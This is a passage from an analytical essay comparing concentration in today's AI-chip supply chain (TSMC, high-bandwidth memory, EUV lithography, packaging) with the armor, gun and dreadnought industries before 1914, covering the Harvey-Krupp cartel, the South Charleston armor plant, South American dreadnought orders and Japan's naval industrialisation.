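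Advanced chips matter most for AI, and TSMC makes more than 90 percent of them, according to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026). Writers often repeat this figure but seldom define "advanced", so it is best read as "nearly all".

TSMC is not the only company that can make such chips. The newest manufacturing generation is called "2 nanometer", which is a label and not a measurement. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Intel and Samsung have the technology but lack outside customers. *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, attributes this to the risk of switching manufacturers. A designer needs years to get a chip working on a new process, and if the process disappoints, the designer may lose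 a whole product generation for the sake of saving a few dollars per chip. SMIC is a generation or more behind and makes Chinese accelerators without EUV.

Fab owners, much like armor-plant owners, worry about idle capacity. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, so an idle fab loses money quickly. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, after $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about the sum and spent months asking customers, and their customers, whether their demand was real. A new fab takes two to three years to build, about as long as a dreadnought, so Wei expected the 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC can spread its risk over many customers, most of whom currently want more chips than it can make, whereas Vickers and Coventry had to guess what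 one navy would order.

### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory reduces the problem with stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Only three companies have a measurable share of this market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50 percent, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

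A year earlier the shares were 64, 15 and 21 percent. Concentration, measured by the sum of the squared shares, therefore fell substantially, from about 4,760 to 3,910. This did not change China's position, because the same three firms in the same two countries still held the whole market. The most likely Chinese entrant is CXMT, whose share of ordinary memory chips (DRAM, the type used in the stacks) rose from 4 to 10 percent over the same year.

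In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC leads here too, with a method called CoWoS. TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, Zeng reports, and some orders are spilling over to other firms. ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China do related work. TSMC also makes chips at a plant in Arizona, but Stratechery notes that they have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

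### Two counts for each step

Each step in both industries has two counts, the number of firms that can do it and the number of rival powers with at least one of those firms. For battleships, the rivals are the eight great powers of 1914, and the firm counts are minimums because they include only the main makers. For chips, the rivals are the United States and China. The US side includes the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose firms make up most of the supply chain and whose governments have broadly followed US restrictions on advanced exports. A chip firm counts if it sells the product commercially.

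| Step | Firms able to do it | Rival powers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy armor, 1914 | At least 17 | 8 of 8 |
| Heavy guns, 1914 | At least 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Heavy mountings, 1914 | At least 13 | 8 of 8 |
| Capital-ship hulls, 1914 | More than 20 | 8 of 8 |
| Accelerator design, 2026 | At least 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Full software for advanced design, 2026 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| DUV lithography, 2026 | 4 | 2 of 2 |
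| EUV lithography, 2026 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| EUV optics, 2026 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Etching and deposition, 2026 | At least 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Newest-generation fabrication, 2026 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2026 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Advanced packaging, 2026 | At least 5 | 2 of 2 |

The chip industry has fewer firms at most steps, but the power to deny a country supplies depends on where those firms are, as with the propeller foundries in the earlier example. A second maker of EUV machines would end the US side's power to deny them to China if it were in Shanghai, but not if it were in Osaka. In 1914 Germany had only one maker of heavy guns, but that was enough to protect the country from a foreign ban.

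The count of rivals is more lenient for ships than for chips. It includes Japan's partial capacity to make mountings in 1914 but not SMIC's older manufacturing processes. Counting SMIC would raise fabrication to 2 of 2, but EUV and high-bandwidth memory would stay at 1 of 2.

The chip results also depend on treating six governments as one side. The United States has Intel and Micron, but no American company sells EUV machines, so that row would be 0 of 2 on a strictly national count. The United States can deny China these machines only while the Netherlands agrees, and in principle the Dutch government could deny them to Intel. The naval result doesn't depend on how countries are grouped, because if the eight powers were divided into alliances, every alliance would still have armor, guns, mountings and hulls.

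### Differences between the goods

The Washington Treaty's members kept 70 capital ships, few enough for the treaty to list each one. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022, as a unit of computing power.

Nvidia's H100 has already become a minor product. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, generally had to keep a capital ship for 20 years before replacing it. A navy that lost its foreign supplier would still have had a useful fleet for a long time, whereas an AI developer that cannot buy new chips starts to fall behind within a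 few years. The machines that make the chips stay useful for longer. About 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a fab that already owns DUV machines can keep printing with them if it can maintain them.

Most accelerators also do commercial work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, out of about 16 million in operation. Battleships, by contrast, had one use, and only navies bought them. Chip suppliers can fund new plants from commercial sales instead of waiting for government orders, but they lose some of those sales when a government bars them from supplying a country. ASML earned 29.1 percent of its 2025 revenue from customers in China, even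 though it needs a license to export EUV machines and some DUV machines.

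## The armor-plate cartel and the US Navy's own plant

By 1914 all eight great powers could make at least some hardened armor, partly because of a cartel. The owners of the Harvey and Krupp processes pooled their patents in a British company, and steelmakers in Britain, France, Germany and the United States held shares in it. The members earned royalties and divided up foreign orders, which gave them some power over price. But they also taught one another the best methods, so none of the four countries could keep good armor from the other three.

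### The Harvey United Steel Company

The patents overlapped from the start. Captain Tolmie Tresidder, a retired army engineer who managed the armor department at John Brown in Sheffield, patented a method of hardening plates with water jets one day before Harvey patented the same thing in the United States, according to *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930* (Corker, 2016), a doctoral thesis based largely on company archives. The owners licensed the two patents together, and Brown paid no Harvey royalties. Krupp's better process also used carburizing and water cooling, so its patents were added to the same licensing package. British makers acquired the Krupp rights in 1895 and American makers in 1898, according to O'Neil's article in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes collection.

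Some histories date the cartel to 1894 and others to 1901. The company records listed in Grace's Guide's *Harvey United Steel Co* probably explain why. Investors set up a Harvey company for Britain in January 1893 and another for continental Europe in July 1894, and the Harvey United Steel Company merged the two in 1901. It therefore seems best to date the looser syndicate of firms using Harvey's process to 1894, and the company that held both sets of patents to 1901. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, also gave 1901 when a member of Parliament asked him about the company (Hansard, 1914). Corker dates its holding of the patents slightly earlier, to 1900.

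Corker names twelve member firms:

| Country | Members |
|---|---|
| Britain | Armstrong, Vickers, John Brown, Cammell, and Beardmore from 1902 |
| France | Schneider, Châtillon, Aciéries de la Marine (Saint-Chamond) |
| Germany | Krupp, Dillingen |
| United States | Bethlehem and Carnegie, until 1908 |

Albert Vickers was chairman. Critics at the time gave longer lists of members. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), the Labour politician Philip Snowden added the British firms Fairfield, Palmers and Hadfields, half a dozen American firms and some Italian ones. Snowden was attacking the whole arms trade and may have confused this group with a syndicate that the British armor makers formed in 1901 to buy nickel. By 1908 that syndicate included Hadfields and the Italian firm Terni. Corker's list seems safer.

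The company didn't last long once it had no patents to license. Harvey's patents expired in 1905 and the others in 1909, ending the royalties on them. The company began returning capital to its shareholders in 1905, and the American members left in 1908 because they saw no further advantage in belonging. Churchill and Corker say it wound up voluntarily in 1912. Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms?*, a history by campaigners against the arms trade, gives 1913, and Grace's Guide still lists it as licensing armor processes in 1914. A company can take months to close and a trade directory may keep an old entry, so neither date is a strong reason to doubt 1912.

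### Royalties, shared markets and shared improvements

The British makers paid Krupp £4 or £5 for each ton of armor they produced. John Brown's plant could make 10,000 tons a year by 1903, so at full output it would have owed Krupp £40,000 to £50,000 a year. Under a separate contract dating from April 1893, the US Navy paid Harvey's American company half a cent a pound, or $11.20 for a ton of 2,240 pounds.

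The government tried twice to get out of that contract. In *United States v. Harvey Steel Co* (1905), it argued that its suppliers used less heat than Harvey's patent described and that the patent was invalid, but the U.S. Supreme Court made it pay. In 1913 the government argued that armor from the Midvale Steel Company was exempt, partly because Midvale did not pack sand around its plates. The Supreme Court rejected this too and upheld a bill of $123,467.23, the royalty on about 11,000 tons. The court noted that the government had bought more than permission to use a patent, since Harvey had also revealed his secret methods and owed the Navy instruction in using them.

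These royalties were a small part of the price. In 1898 Congress capped the price of armor for several new ships at $400 a ton, plus the $11.20 royalty, which added less than 3 percent, according to a document on GovInfo, the US government's online archive.

The cartel also divided orders from countries that had no member firm. This probably did more to raise prices, since a navy that asked several members for bids could not expect them to compete. A League of Nations commission concluded in 1921 that international arms rings had kept prices high by playing countries off against one another. Its conclusion covered the arms trade as a whole and is hard to convert into dollars per ton of armor.

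Corker views the cartel more favorably and regards such syndicates as an efficient way to share knowledge and cut production costs. The nickel syndicate did save its members money. Hadfields, which made shells and cast armor, paid about £30 a ton less than the market price for nickel after it joined. Krupp armor was about 4 percent nickel, so that saving would have taken a little over £1 off the cost of a ton of plate, compared with a royalty of £4 or £5. These figures don't show whether any of the saving reached the navies.

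Krupp required its licensees to report any improvements they made. When Vickers developed a version of Krupp armor that did not need carburizing, it freely shared the details with Krupp. An improvement in one country could soon reach the others, so a navy could not expect its own steelmaker's advances to keep it ahead for long.

If Germany had managed to keep Krupp armor for its own ships, British ships would have needed Harvey plates about 9 percent thicker for the same protection. According to Corker, Krupp sold the process instead because the Admiralty would never have ordered plates from a German firm, so royalties were the only way to earn money from the armor on British battleships. The sale may also have looked fairly harmless in 1895, before the German Navy Acts of 1898 and 1900. But British makers went on paying Krupp royalties into the dreadnought years, when the two countries were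 in an open naval race.

The cartel raised the price of armor somewhat for every navy that bought from its members, and it spread the best process to all four of their countries. Charging for the process conflicted with withholding it, because a patent owner earns royalties only when other firms use the process and would have lost that income by refusing a license to a rival country's steelmaker. No single government could easily have ordered such a refusal either, because the members came under four governments that did not trust one another.

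A license was also hard to take back. In 1902 Vickers licensed Krupp's designs for shell fuzes on terms similar to those for armor, with royalties due for 15 years. According to Arming All Sides' *Vickers and Krupp* (2014), Britain suspended the payments when the two countries went to war in 1914, but Vickers kept making the fuzes. It sold the British government an estimated 14 million of a single type, with the royalty still included in the price. After the war Krupp claimed more than £300,000, and in 1926 Vickers paid £40,000. Krupp was never able to stop British factories from using what it had taught them.

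### The US Navy's quarrel with its suppliers

American officials complained about the prices that a few American firms charged the Navy, which the cartel does little to explain. Bethlehem won the first armor contract in 1887 at about $536 a ton, according to *History of Armor Plate*, a compilation that the steelmakers' own association published in 1899. The Navy wanted a second supplier. Andrew Carnegie began building an armor plant but stopped work when officials insisted on detailed specifications and on inspecting every stage of manufacture. He thought the Navy should just shoot at the plates and buy those that resisted. He resumed only after President Benjamin Harrison appealed to him personally. In early 1893 the Navy ordered about 3,000 tons from Carnegie and 3,500 from Bethlehem at roughly the prices it had paid before, so the second supplier gave it more armor but no obvious discount.

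In 1893 a lawyer for four workers at Carnegie's company offered Henry Clay Frick, Carnegie's partner, evidence that the company was cheating on its armor contract. Frick sent the lawyer away, and the lawyer went to the government, which promised the workers a quarter of any fine. A board of inquiry heard only the informants' side and found against the company. The Navy wanted a penalty of 15 percent of the contract's value, but President Grover Cleveland reduced it to 10 percent, or $140,484.94. The informants' share would have been about $35,000.

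American Heritage's *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025), an essay that takes the company's side, calls the case absurd. The Navy had rejected only three plates. Most of the others exceeded the contract's requirements by about 5 percent and a few by 20 percent, and the Navy reasoned that all of them should have been as good as the best. Charles Schwab, who ran the works, had also patched blowholes, small cavities left as the steel cooled, while the inspectors were away. He told Congress that good armor always had blowholes and that the additive that prevented them would have weakened the plate.

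Schwab may have been right about the metal, but the Navy was still entitled to know that its supplier was hiding defects the contract prohibited. The essay gives this too little weight. Its explanation of why the company paid is more convincing. Carnegie and Frick might have won in court, but the Navy could have canceled the contract during the case, leaving them with armor nobody else would buy.

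The government also had some power, because the Navy was practically the only American customer for armor and Congress could set a maximum price by law. Besides the $400 limit, Congress set a limit of $300 a ton, including royalties, for other ships. But a low limit helped only if a manufacturer would accept orders at that price.

Midvale later became a third supplier. By 1913, when Woodrow Wilson became president, the few companies that could make armor were often submitting nearly identical bids. The Navy's own rules may have been enough to cause this, though it looked like a conspiracy. The Navy worried that a company that lost a large contract would leave the business and be unavailable in wartime, so it gave an equal share of the order to each company that matched the lowest bid.

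Suppose the order is for 9,000 tons and all three companies bid $454 a ton. Each sells 3,000 tons. If one bids $420, the other two match it, and each still sells 3,000 tons. The low bidder gives up $34 a ton, or $102,000, and gains no extra work. A company that understood the rule would bid high without consulting anyone. Nearly identical bids are therefore weak evidence of collusion, although Carnegie and Bethlehem had belonged to an international cartel until 1908 and knew how to cooperate. The rule the Navy had chosen was an expensive way to keep three plants open.

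Britain had a similar argument. In Hansard (1913), Thomas Macnamara, speaking for the Admiralty, was asked whether a "ring" of armor makers had the Admiralty at its mercy. He would say only that "so far there has not been absolutely open competition". A parliamentary committee had just reported that the Admiralty spent its armor money with due economy, as far as fighting efficiency allowed. In March 1914 Churchill suggested that Britain might buy armor abroad. A Sheffield member objected that British firms had built expensive plants expecting government orders. Snowden pointed out that this member was a trustee for lenders to both Vickers and Cammell Laird.

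### The plant at South Charleston

Josephus Daniels, Wilson's Secretary of the Navy, wanted the government to make its own armor. He expected the plant to be a "yardstick" that would show the true cost of production. *Origins*, a page on a website about the plant's history, adds that he saw the threat of government production as the only way to get reasonable bids. That threat could lower bids even if the government never built anything, but the plant could serve as a yardstick only if it produced enough armor to give a reliable cost.

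The Navy estimated that a plant able to make 10,000 tons a year would cost $8,446,000. It expected to make armor for $314 a ton, when the companies were receiving $454. At full output, the $140 difference would save $1.4 million a year, enough to recover the cost of the plant in about six years.

The expected saving depended on the plant being busy. Secretary Herbert had earlier allowed 10 percent of a plant's value each year for upkeep. At that rate, upkeep would be $844,600 a year, or about $84 a ton at full output and $169 a ton at half output. The extra $84 a ton would use up more than half of the expected saving. Daniels was planning for the large fleet program of 1916, so full output may have seemed a safe assumption.

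The steel companies fought the proposal and lost. Congress authorized the plant on 29 August 1916, according to a West Virginia state history page, *Naval Ordnance Plant in South Charleston*. The Charleston Chamber of Commerce gave the government a site of about 205 acres, and Daniels broke ground a year later. Influenza, shortages of labor and housing, and poor transport then delayed the work, according to *Construction* on the plant-history website. The shell works poured its first steel in June 1918, but the armor works did not start until February 1921.

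Armor production began four and a half years after Congress voted for the plant. War conditions caused some of the delay, but the interval is still a useful measure of how long a new armor plant could take. The United States already had three experienced armor makers, and its navy had studied Harvey's methods since 1891. A country without such experience would probably have needed longer.

The Navy suspended operations at the armor works in February 1922, after a year of production and in the same month that the United States signed the Washington Treaty. American Heritage says that the plant produced a single batch of armor, ran millions of dollars over budget, and could make plate only at nearly double the companies' price. It concludes that the whole affair was "government incompetence", as both customer and manufacturer.

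The evidence on cost is thin. A state marker transcribed in Historical Marker Database's *Ordnance Plant* gives a cost of "over ten million dollars", at least 18 percent above the estimate. But the site also included works for shells and gun parts, so the two figures may not cover the same thing, and American prices had risen sharply since the Navy made its estimate. The cost per ton is even weaker evidence, because the first plates from any new armor works were likely to be expensive, and this one had no time to improve or to spread its fixed costs over many orders. The essay does not mention the treaty, which ended most of the demand the plant was supposed to meet.

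In *Birch rod to arsenal*, a dissertation about the plant, Camp (2002) agrees that it failed in its intended purpose but argues that it pioneered the yardstick principle, which the government used again for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power agency founded in 1933. Franklin Roosevelt had been Daniels's assistant secretary and took the idea with him to the White House. Officials also used the idle plant as what Camp calls a "birch rod", a threat to make private industry accept fair labor standards.

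Both verdicts can be partly right. The plant failed as a source of cheap armor. It wasn't much better as a yardstick for prices, because it ran for only one year and could not show what armor cost at a normal rate of production. Camp's case for its later influence is stronger, but much of it concerns electricity and labor policy. The most important claim for armor, that the threat of a government plant restrained the companies' prices, remains uncertain. Comparing bids before and after 1916 would be the obvious test, but wartime inflation and then the treaty make that difficult.

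The plant did reopen, although American Heritage says it never did. The Navy kept it on standby with a small crew through years of ridicule. Clio's *South Charleston Industrial Park (Formerly Naval Ordnance Plant)* mentions a newspaper that called it a "lump of steel" in 1931 and a congressman who proposed selling it in 1937. In June 1939 the Navy agreed to pay Carnegie-Illinois Steel, a successor to the company it had fined in the 1890s, its costs plus a fixed fee to run the plant. By the end of the war Carnegie-Illinois had produced more in its field than all other naval ordnance plants combined, according to Century Strong's *1939*. At its wartime peak the armor shop could produce 7,000 tons a month, more than eight times the rate Daniels had planned.

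## Warship exports and buyers without their own industry

Brazil, Argentina and Chile had no works that could produce heavy armor, big guns or a dreadnought's hull, so they could not threaten to make their own armor, as the US Navy could when it disliked its suppliers' prices. They ordered eight dreadnoughts from foreign yards between 1907 and 1914. No exporting government stopped an order until war broke out in Europe, even though the buyers' dependence would seem to have made their orders easy to block.

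### The South American dreadnought race

Argentina and Chile ended a naval race by treaty in May 1902. With Britain mediating, they agreed to buy no more warships for five years without giving 18 months' notice. Britain then bought two battleships that its own yards were building for Chile, and Japan bought two armored cruisers that Argentina had ordered in Italy. Because other navies wanted the unfinished ships, Argentina and Chile could give them up without losing all the money they had spent. But Brazil had not joined the treaty, and in December 1904 its congress approved money for 28 warships.

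Armstrong and Vickers were then the only private firms in Britain that made heavy naval guns. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'*, a master's thesis (Erhart, 2019), describes how they submitted a joint bid that other British shipbuilders could not compete with. Coffee and rubber exports were making Brazil rich, and the Rothschild bank in London handled its finances. In July 1906 Brazil signed a £4.8 million contract for three battleships of about 13,000 tons. HMS Dreadnought soon made the design obsolete, and in January 1907 Armstrong began dismantling the work it had done. A new contract in February provided for three dreadnoughts, with a deposit of £1.7 million.

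| Buyer | Ships | Builders | Ordered | Main guns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Minas Geraes, São Paulo | Armstrong, Vickers | 1907 | Twelve 12-inch | Delivered in 1910 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | Armstrong | 1907, final design 1911 | Fourteen 12-inch | Sold to the Ottoman Empire in 1913 |
| Argentina | Rivadavia, Moreno | Fore River, New York Shipbuilding | 1910 | Twelve 12-inch | Delivered in 1914 and 1915 |
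| Chile | Almirante Latorre, Almirante Cochrane | Armstrong | 1911 and 1912 | Ten 14-inch | Bought by Britain during the war |
| Brazil | Riachuelo | Armstrong | 1914 | Eight 15-inch | Canceled in 1915 |

Armstrong worked hard to keep the order for Brazil's third ship, Rio de Janeiro. The coffee trade ran into trouble in 1908, and Brazil asked to postpone the ship. Armstrong's chairman, Andrew Noble, urged that the keel be laid at once in the berth Minas Geraes had just left, and the board twice refused a delay. Foreign banks lent Brazil the money, and work began in March 1910. Two months later Brazil stopped the work and asked for a more powerful ship. Armstrong sent its chief salesman, Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, who secured an order for a 32,000-ton ship with 14-inch guns at £2.864 million.

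The next navy minister preferred 12-inch guns, so d'Eyncourt sailed to Brazil again in March 1911 with new designs. In June the minister signed a £2.675 million contract for a ship with fourteen 12-inch guns, more than any battleship had ever carried. Erhart cites the naval historian David Topliss, who suspected that the minister chose the number for political reasons. The minister had ruled out bigger guns, and a ship with only ten or twelve 12-inch guns would have looked no better than Minas Geraes while costing more.

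Argentina sent most of its exports down the River Plate, where a small hostile fleet could have blockaded them. In 1908 its foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed that Argentina demand one of Brazil's dreadnoughts and invade if Brazil refused. The plan leaked to the newspapers and he had to resign. In December the Argentine congress voted $55 million for the navy instead.

Argentina's naval commission then exploited the competition among sellers. It issued vague requirements, and 38 firms replied with 134 tenders, 67 of them for battleships. The commission twice wrote the features it liked best into a new specification and sent it to all the bidders. Argentina could not build a battleship itself, but this process gave it a good deal of design advice at the bidders' expense. John Biles, a professor of naval architecture at Glasgow, complained in a letter to The Times that the process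 had spread British practice to shipbuilders all over the world. He estimated the bidders' total costs at £80,000 to £100,000. Biles wrote only after the British had lost the contract, but his complaint seems fair.

The Fore River yard in Massachusetts offered the lowest price, £78.3 a ton, compared with £85.9 for the Italian bid, £86.3 for the British, £87.4 for the French and £88.2 for the German. For a ship of 27,500 tons, the American bid was £220,000 below the British one. Fore River also promised delivery in 24 months, at least nine months sooner than Armstrong. When the British pressed to lower their bid by $570,000, Charles Sherrill, the American minister in Buenos Aires, asked Washington for help. Among other things, the State Department let him offer funds for a Pan-American conference in the city and promise to discourage Brazil and Uruguay from questioning jurisdiction over the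 River Plate. In January 1910 the commission chose Fore River by seven votes to six.

Grant's *Corruption and Transparency in the Global Arms Business, 1870-1914* places arms purchases on a scale from merit, where field tests and formal bidding decide, to corruption. Diplomatic pressure counts toward corruption if it produces a result contrary to merit, and price falls somewhere between. Argentina's order belongs near the middle, since the cheapest bidder won, but only after diplomats had intervened. Delivery was slower than promised. In March 1913, ten months after *Rivadavia* should have been complete, Bethlehem had delivered only six of the ship's twelve guns.

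Chile's navy had close ties to Britain's and was fairly open about preferring Britain. The Chilean legislature authorized a loan of £4.48 million, and the ships' specification called for British-made guns. The American minister protested, but Chile only extended the deadline. Germany sent its new battlecruiser Von der Tann to South America, partly as an advertisement. The United States offered a $25 million loan and sent the battleship Delaware, whose captain had orders to let Chilean officials inspect everything except the equipment for aiming the guns. Armstrong won the order with Rothschild financing and a price about $1 million a ship below the American one. Bethlehem received $2 million in orders for coastal artillery as a consolation.

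### Why exporting governments seldom refused

In *Rulers, guns, and money*, a history of the arms trade before 1914, Grant argues that arms firms could no longer survive on orders from their own governments. They sold abroad for profit, while persuading their governments that the sales brought national prestige. Building a battleship for a foreign navy also kept a slipway and its skilled workers busy between irregular home orders. Many British officials liked this because foreign customers helped pay for shipbuilding capacity that Britain might need in a war.

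A refusal would also have achieved little. Shipbuilders in five countries bid for Argentina's battleships, so a buyer turned away by one government could have gone to any of the other four. In 1906 the United States asked Brazil to halt its naval program. Brazil's foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, answered that agreeing would make his country a puppet, like Cuba. Within four years American diplomats were pushing hard to sell battleships to neighboring Argentina, and the US Navy had agreed to install its own fire-control system on the ships.

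Britain had a strategic reason to worry about these exports. In July 1908 Arthur Lee warned the Commons that the sudden addition of three dreadnoughts to any first-class navy would upset British planning. The journalist Gerard Fiennes calculated that, with Brazil's ships, Germany could nearly equal Britain in dreadnoughts by March 1912. Newspapers variously named Germany, Japan, the United States and Britain itself as the secret buyer. McKenna replied that Britain's lead was large enough, and the government let the contracts stand. But Britain could not control a resale once the ships had left. The Spectator proposed a treaty giving Britain the first option to buy them for five years. The United States obtained a right of first refusal in its contract with Argentina, although by 1914 the US Navy no longer wanted the ships.

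Governments could not always control their own bankers either. By autumn 1913 Brazil was short of money, other navies had moved to 14-inch guns, and the battleship Rio de Janeiro was for sale. The French government wanted Greece to have the ship, mainly to keep it from Italy. Greece offered the contract price plus £50,000 but could not raise the cash in time. On 29 December the Ottoman Empire, Greece's main rival, bought the ship with a deposit of £1.25 million and a promise of £940,000 more within six weeks. Périer, a French bank, provided the loan. Erhart treats this as an embarrassment for the French government. It also shows that a state does not necessarily control every firm inside its borders.

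Buying a dreadnought could leave a country dependent on foreign help for years. A British naval officer predicted in 1908 that Brazil's new ships would soon be useless without a suitable dock, and Brazil bought a floating one from Vickers. In 1918, 14 of the 18 boilers on the Brazilian dreadnought São Paulo failed on a voyage to New York for modernization. Ninety sailors from an American battleship made emergency repairs, and the ship stayed in New York until 1920. A government could in principle have refused such help, which would have disabled a ship slowly instead of preventing its delivery. But refusing repairs had the same weakness as refusing to sell, because several countries could repair or sell such ships.

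### The ships Britain took in 1914

In the summer of 1914 British yards were finishing two dreadnoughts for the Ottoman navy. Vickers had built Reşadiye, with ten 13.5-inch guns, and Armstrong had nearly completed Sultan Osman I, formerly Rio de Janeiro. Britain seized Reşadiye on 31 July and Sultan Osman I on 3 August, the day before it declared war on Germany. The ships joined the Royal Navy as HMS Erin and HMS Agincourt.

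The seizures gave Britain two modern battleships almost immediately and ensured that no enemy would get them. They also angered people in the Ottoman Empire, where a public foundation had collected donations for new warships. The Ottoman government signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August, after talks that had begun before Britain took either ship. The common account that anger over the seizures brought the empire into the war on Germany's side is therefore doubtful as a full explanation.

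The seizures probably mattered more for what they let Germany do next. Two German warships, the battlecruiser Goeben and the light cruiser Breslau, reached the Dardanelles on 10 August with British ships in pursuit. The Ottoman government announced that it had bought them, and it could present them to the public as replacements for the ships Britain had taken. Their German crews stayed aboard. In late October the two ships took part in an attack on Russian ports in the Black Sea, which brought the empire into the war. The Ottomans might well have joined Germany anyway, so the seizures should not be blamed for all of the later fighting. But Britain had made a hostile decision easier to defend in Constantinople, while adding two ships to a fleet that was already larger than Germany's.

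The denial was also incomplete, because within two weeks the Ottomans had the battlecruiser Goeben from Germany. Germany could spare the ship because it was unlikely to get home from the Mediterranean and was more useful to Germany under an Ottoman flag. A refused buyer could therefore still find a seller in wartime if the seller had a strong political reason to help, though the Ottomans received one capital ship instead of two.

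Britain treated Chile more carefully, because its explosives industry depended on Chilean nitrates. Work on Almirante Latorre stopped in August, and Britain bought the ship in September instead of simply seizing it. Armstrong finished it a year later as HMS Canada. Britain also bought the incomplete Almirante Cochrane in 1918 and converted it into the aircraft carrier HMS Eagle. Chile bought Almirante Latorre back in 1920. It had gone without a dreadnought for more than five years, but it had fought no war in that time, and neither had its neighbors fought each other. The main cost to Britain was the purchase price, part of which it recovered. (The Washington Treaty later barred its members from using in war the warships they were building for other countries.)

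Like Chile, Argentina could not build its own dreadnoughts, but it received the ones it had ordered because they were built in the United States, which was neutral until 1917. It took over Rivadavia in late August 1914 and Moreno the following February. The British and German ambassadors each urged Washington to keep the other side from getting the ships. According to Erhart, French bankers acting for Russia offered twice the contract price, intending to pass the ships on to Greece, but Argentina turned them down.

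### Salamis and its American guns

Greece had ordered its own dreadnought, Salamis, in 1912. The AG Vulcan yard in Hamburg was building the hull, and Bethlehem was making the eight 14-inch guns in Pennsylvania. Once the war began, Bethlehem could not ship the guns past the British navy to Germany. On 3 November 1914 Charles Schwab, who by then ran Bethlehem, offered the guns and their turrets to Churchill.

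The Admiralty designed four monitors, slow, shallow-draft ships for bombarding coasts, and gave each two of the guns. Harland & Wolff laid down the first, HMS Abercrombie, on 12 December 1914 and completed it on 29 May 1915, less than six months later. At 6,150 tons it was much smaller and simpler than a dreadnought, but the Admiralty also avoided the usual wait for guns and mountings because these were already finished.

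AG Vulcan launched the hull of Salamis in November 1914, but the ship never received its guns, and breakers scrapped it in 1932. Splitting the order between two countries had made Greece more vulnerable, because losing either the hull or the guns would leave it without a usable battleship. The British navy was trying to cut off Germany, and Bethlehem sold the guns it could not deliver to another customer, so Greece lost the ship without any government having set out to deny it one. In place of Salamis, Greece had only two old American battleships, which it had bought in June 1914 as a stopgap.

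### When a refusal could work

These buyers lacked their own industry both before and after August 1914, but the war reduced the number of available sellers. American and German firms were already competing for Chile's order in 1911, so Chile could have bought from them if Britain had refused. During the war, German yards could not deliver ships overseas, and British and French yards had to give priority to their own navies. The United States was the main seller left, and it had taken more than four years to deliver each of Argentina's dreadnoughts. Even a buyer with cash and a willing American yard would probably have had to wait until after the war for its ship.

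Britain's timing also mattered because the Ottomans had spent years and large sums on ships that were nearly ready, and they could not recover the lost time by ordering elsewhere. A refusal in 1911, when Vickers received the order for Reşadiye, would have given them three years to find another builder. But a government that waits until the last moment must have the ship in its own port and be willing to break or override a contract, which future customers will notice. Britain could accept that damage to its reputation in a major war, but in peacetime, when its yards were competing with four other countries for orders, the same action would have driven buyers to its rivals.

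## How Japan replaced its British suppliers

Japan began in much the same position as Brazil and Chile. When it went to war with Russia in 1904, British yards had built all six of its battleships and 16 of its 24 destroyers, according to Batson's *The Newcastle shipyards in world history* (2018). Unlike Brazil and Chile, which simply bought finished ships, Japan used its orders to learn how to build later ships itself. In 1920 the Kure Naval Arsenal, near Hiroshima, completed Nagato, the world's first battleship with 16-inch guns.

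### Learning from the ships on order

*Purpose of the Establishment of the Kure Naval Arsenal* (Chida, 2019) describes a routine that the navy repeated for each new type of weapon. It ordered the weapon abroad and sent engineers to the maker, while preparing a plant at home. When the engineers came back, they trained Japanese workmen by having them repair and alter the imported weapon, and eventually the plant made one like it.

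The navy favored suppliers that would teach it. In the late 1880s Yamanouchi Masuji, a gunnery officer stationed in Austria, was comparing European quick-firing guns. Krupp had armed most Japanese warships since the early 1870s, but it refused to show him its works. At Armstrong, Andrew Noble, later the company's chairman, led him straight into the factory, took apart and reassembled a gun in front of him, and explained the shells and charges. Japan adopted Armstrong's 12-centimeter gun in 1889, and Armstrong displaced Krupp as the navy's gun supplier. By 1897 Kure was making guns of this size itself, although it still bought machines and steel from Armstrong.

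In February 1893 the Japanese parliament approved the country's first two modern battleships, Fuji and Yashima. That July the navy told Yamanouchi to investigate the steel for 12-inch guns. In 1894 Mera, a naval student working on smaller warships at Armstrong, got permission to stay three more years because the firm was about to build Yashima. The naval attaché in London had pointed out that no Japanese student had yet had a proper chance to work on a battleship. From 1895 ten workmen and two technicians spent two years with Armstrong and other gunmakers, which Yamanouchi thought far more effective than bringing foreign teachers to Japan. In 1900 Hasebe Kosaburō, a steel specialist, went to Vickers, which was building the battleship Mikasa, and studied how the firm made armor.

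### Guns, armor and a slipway at Kure

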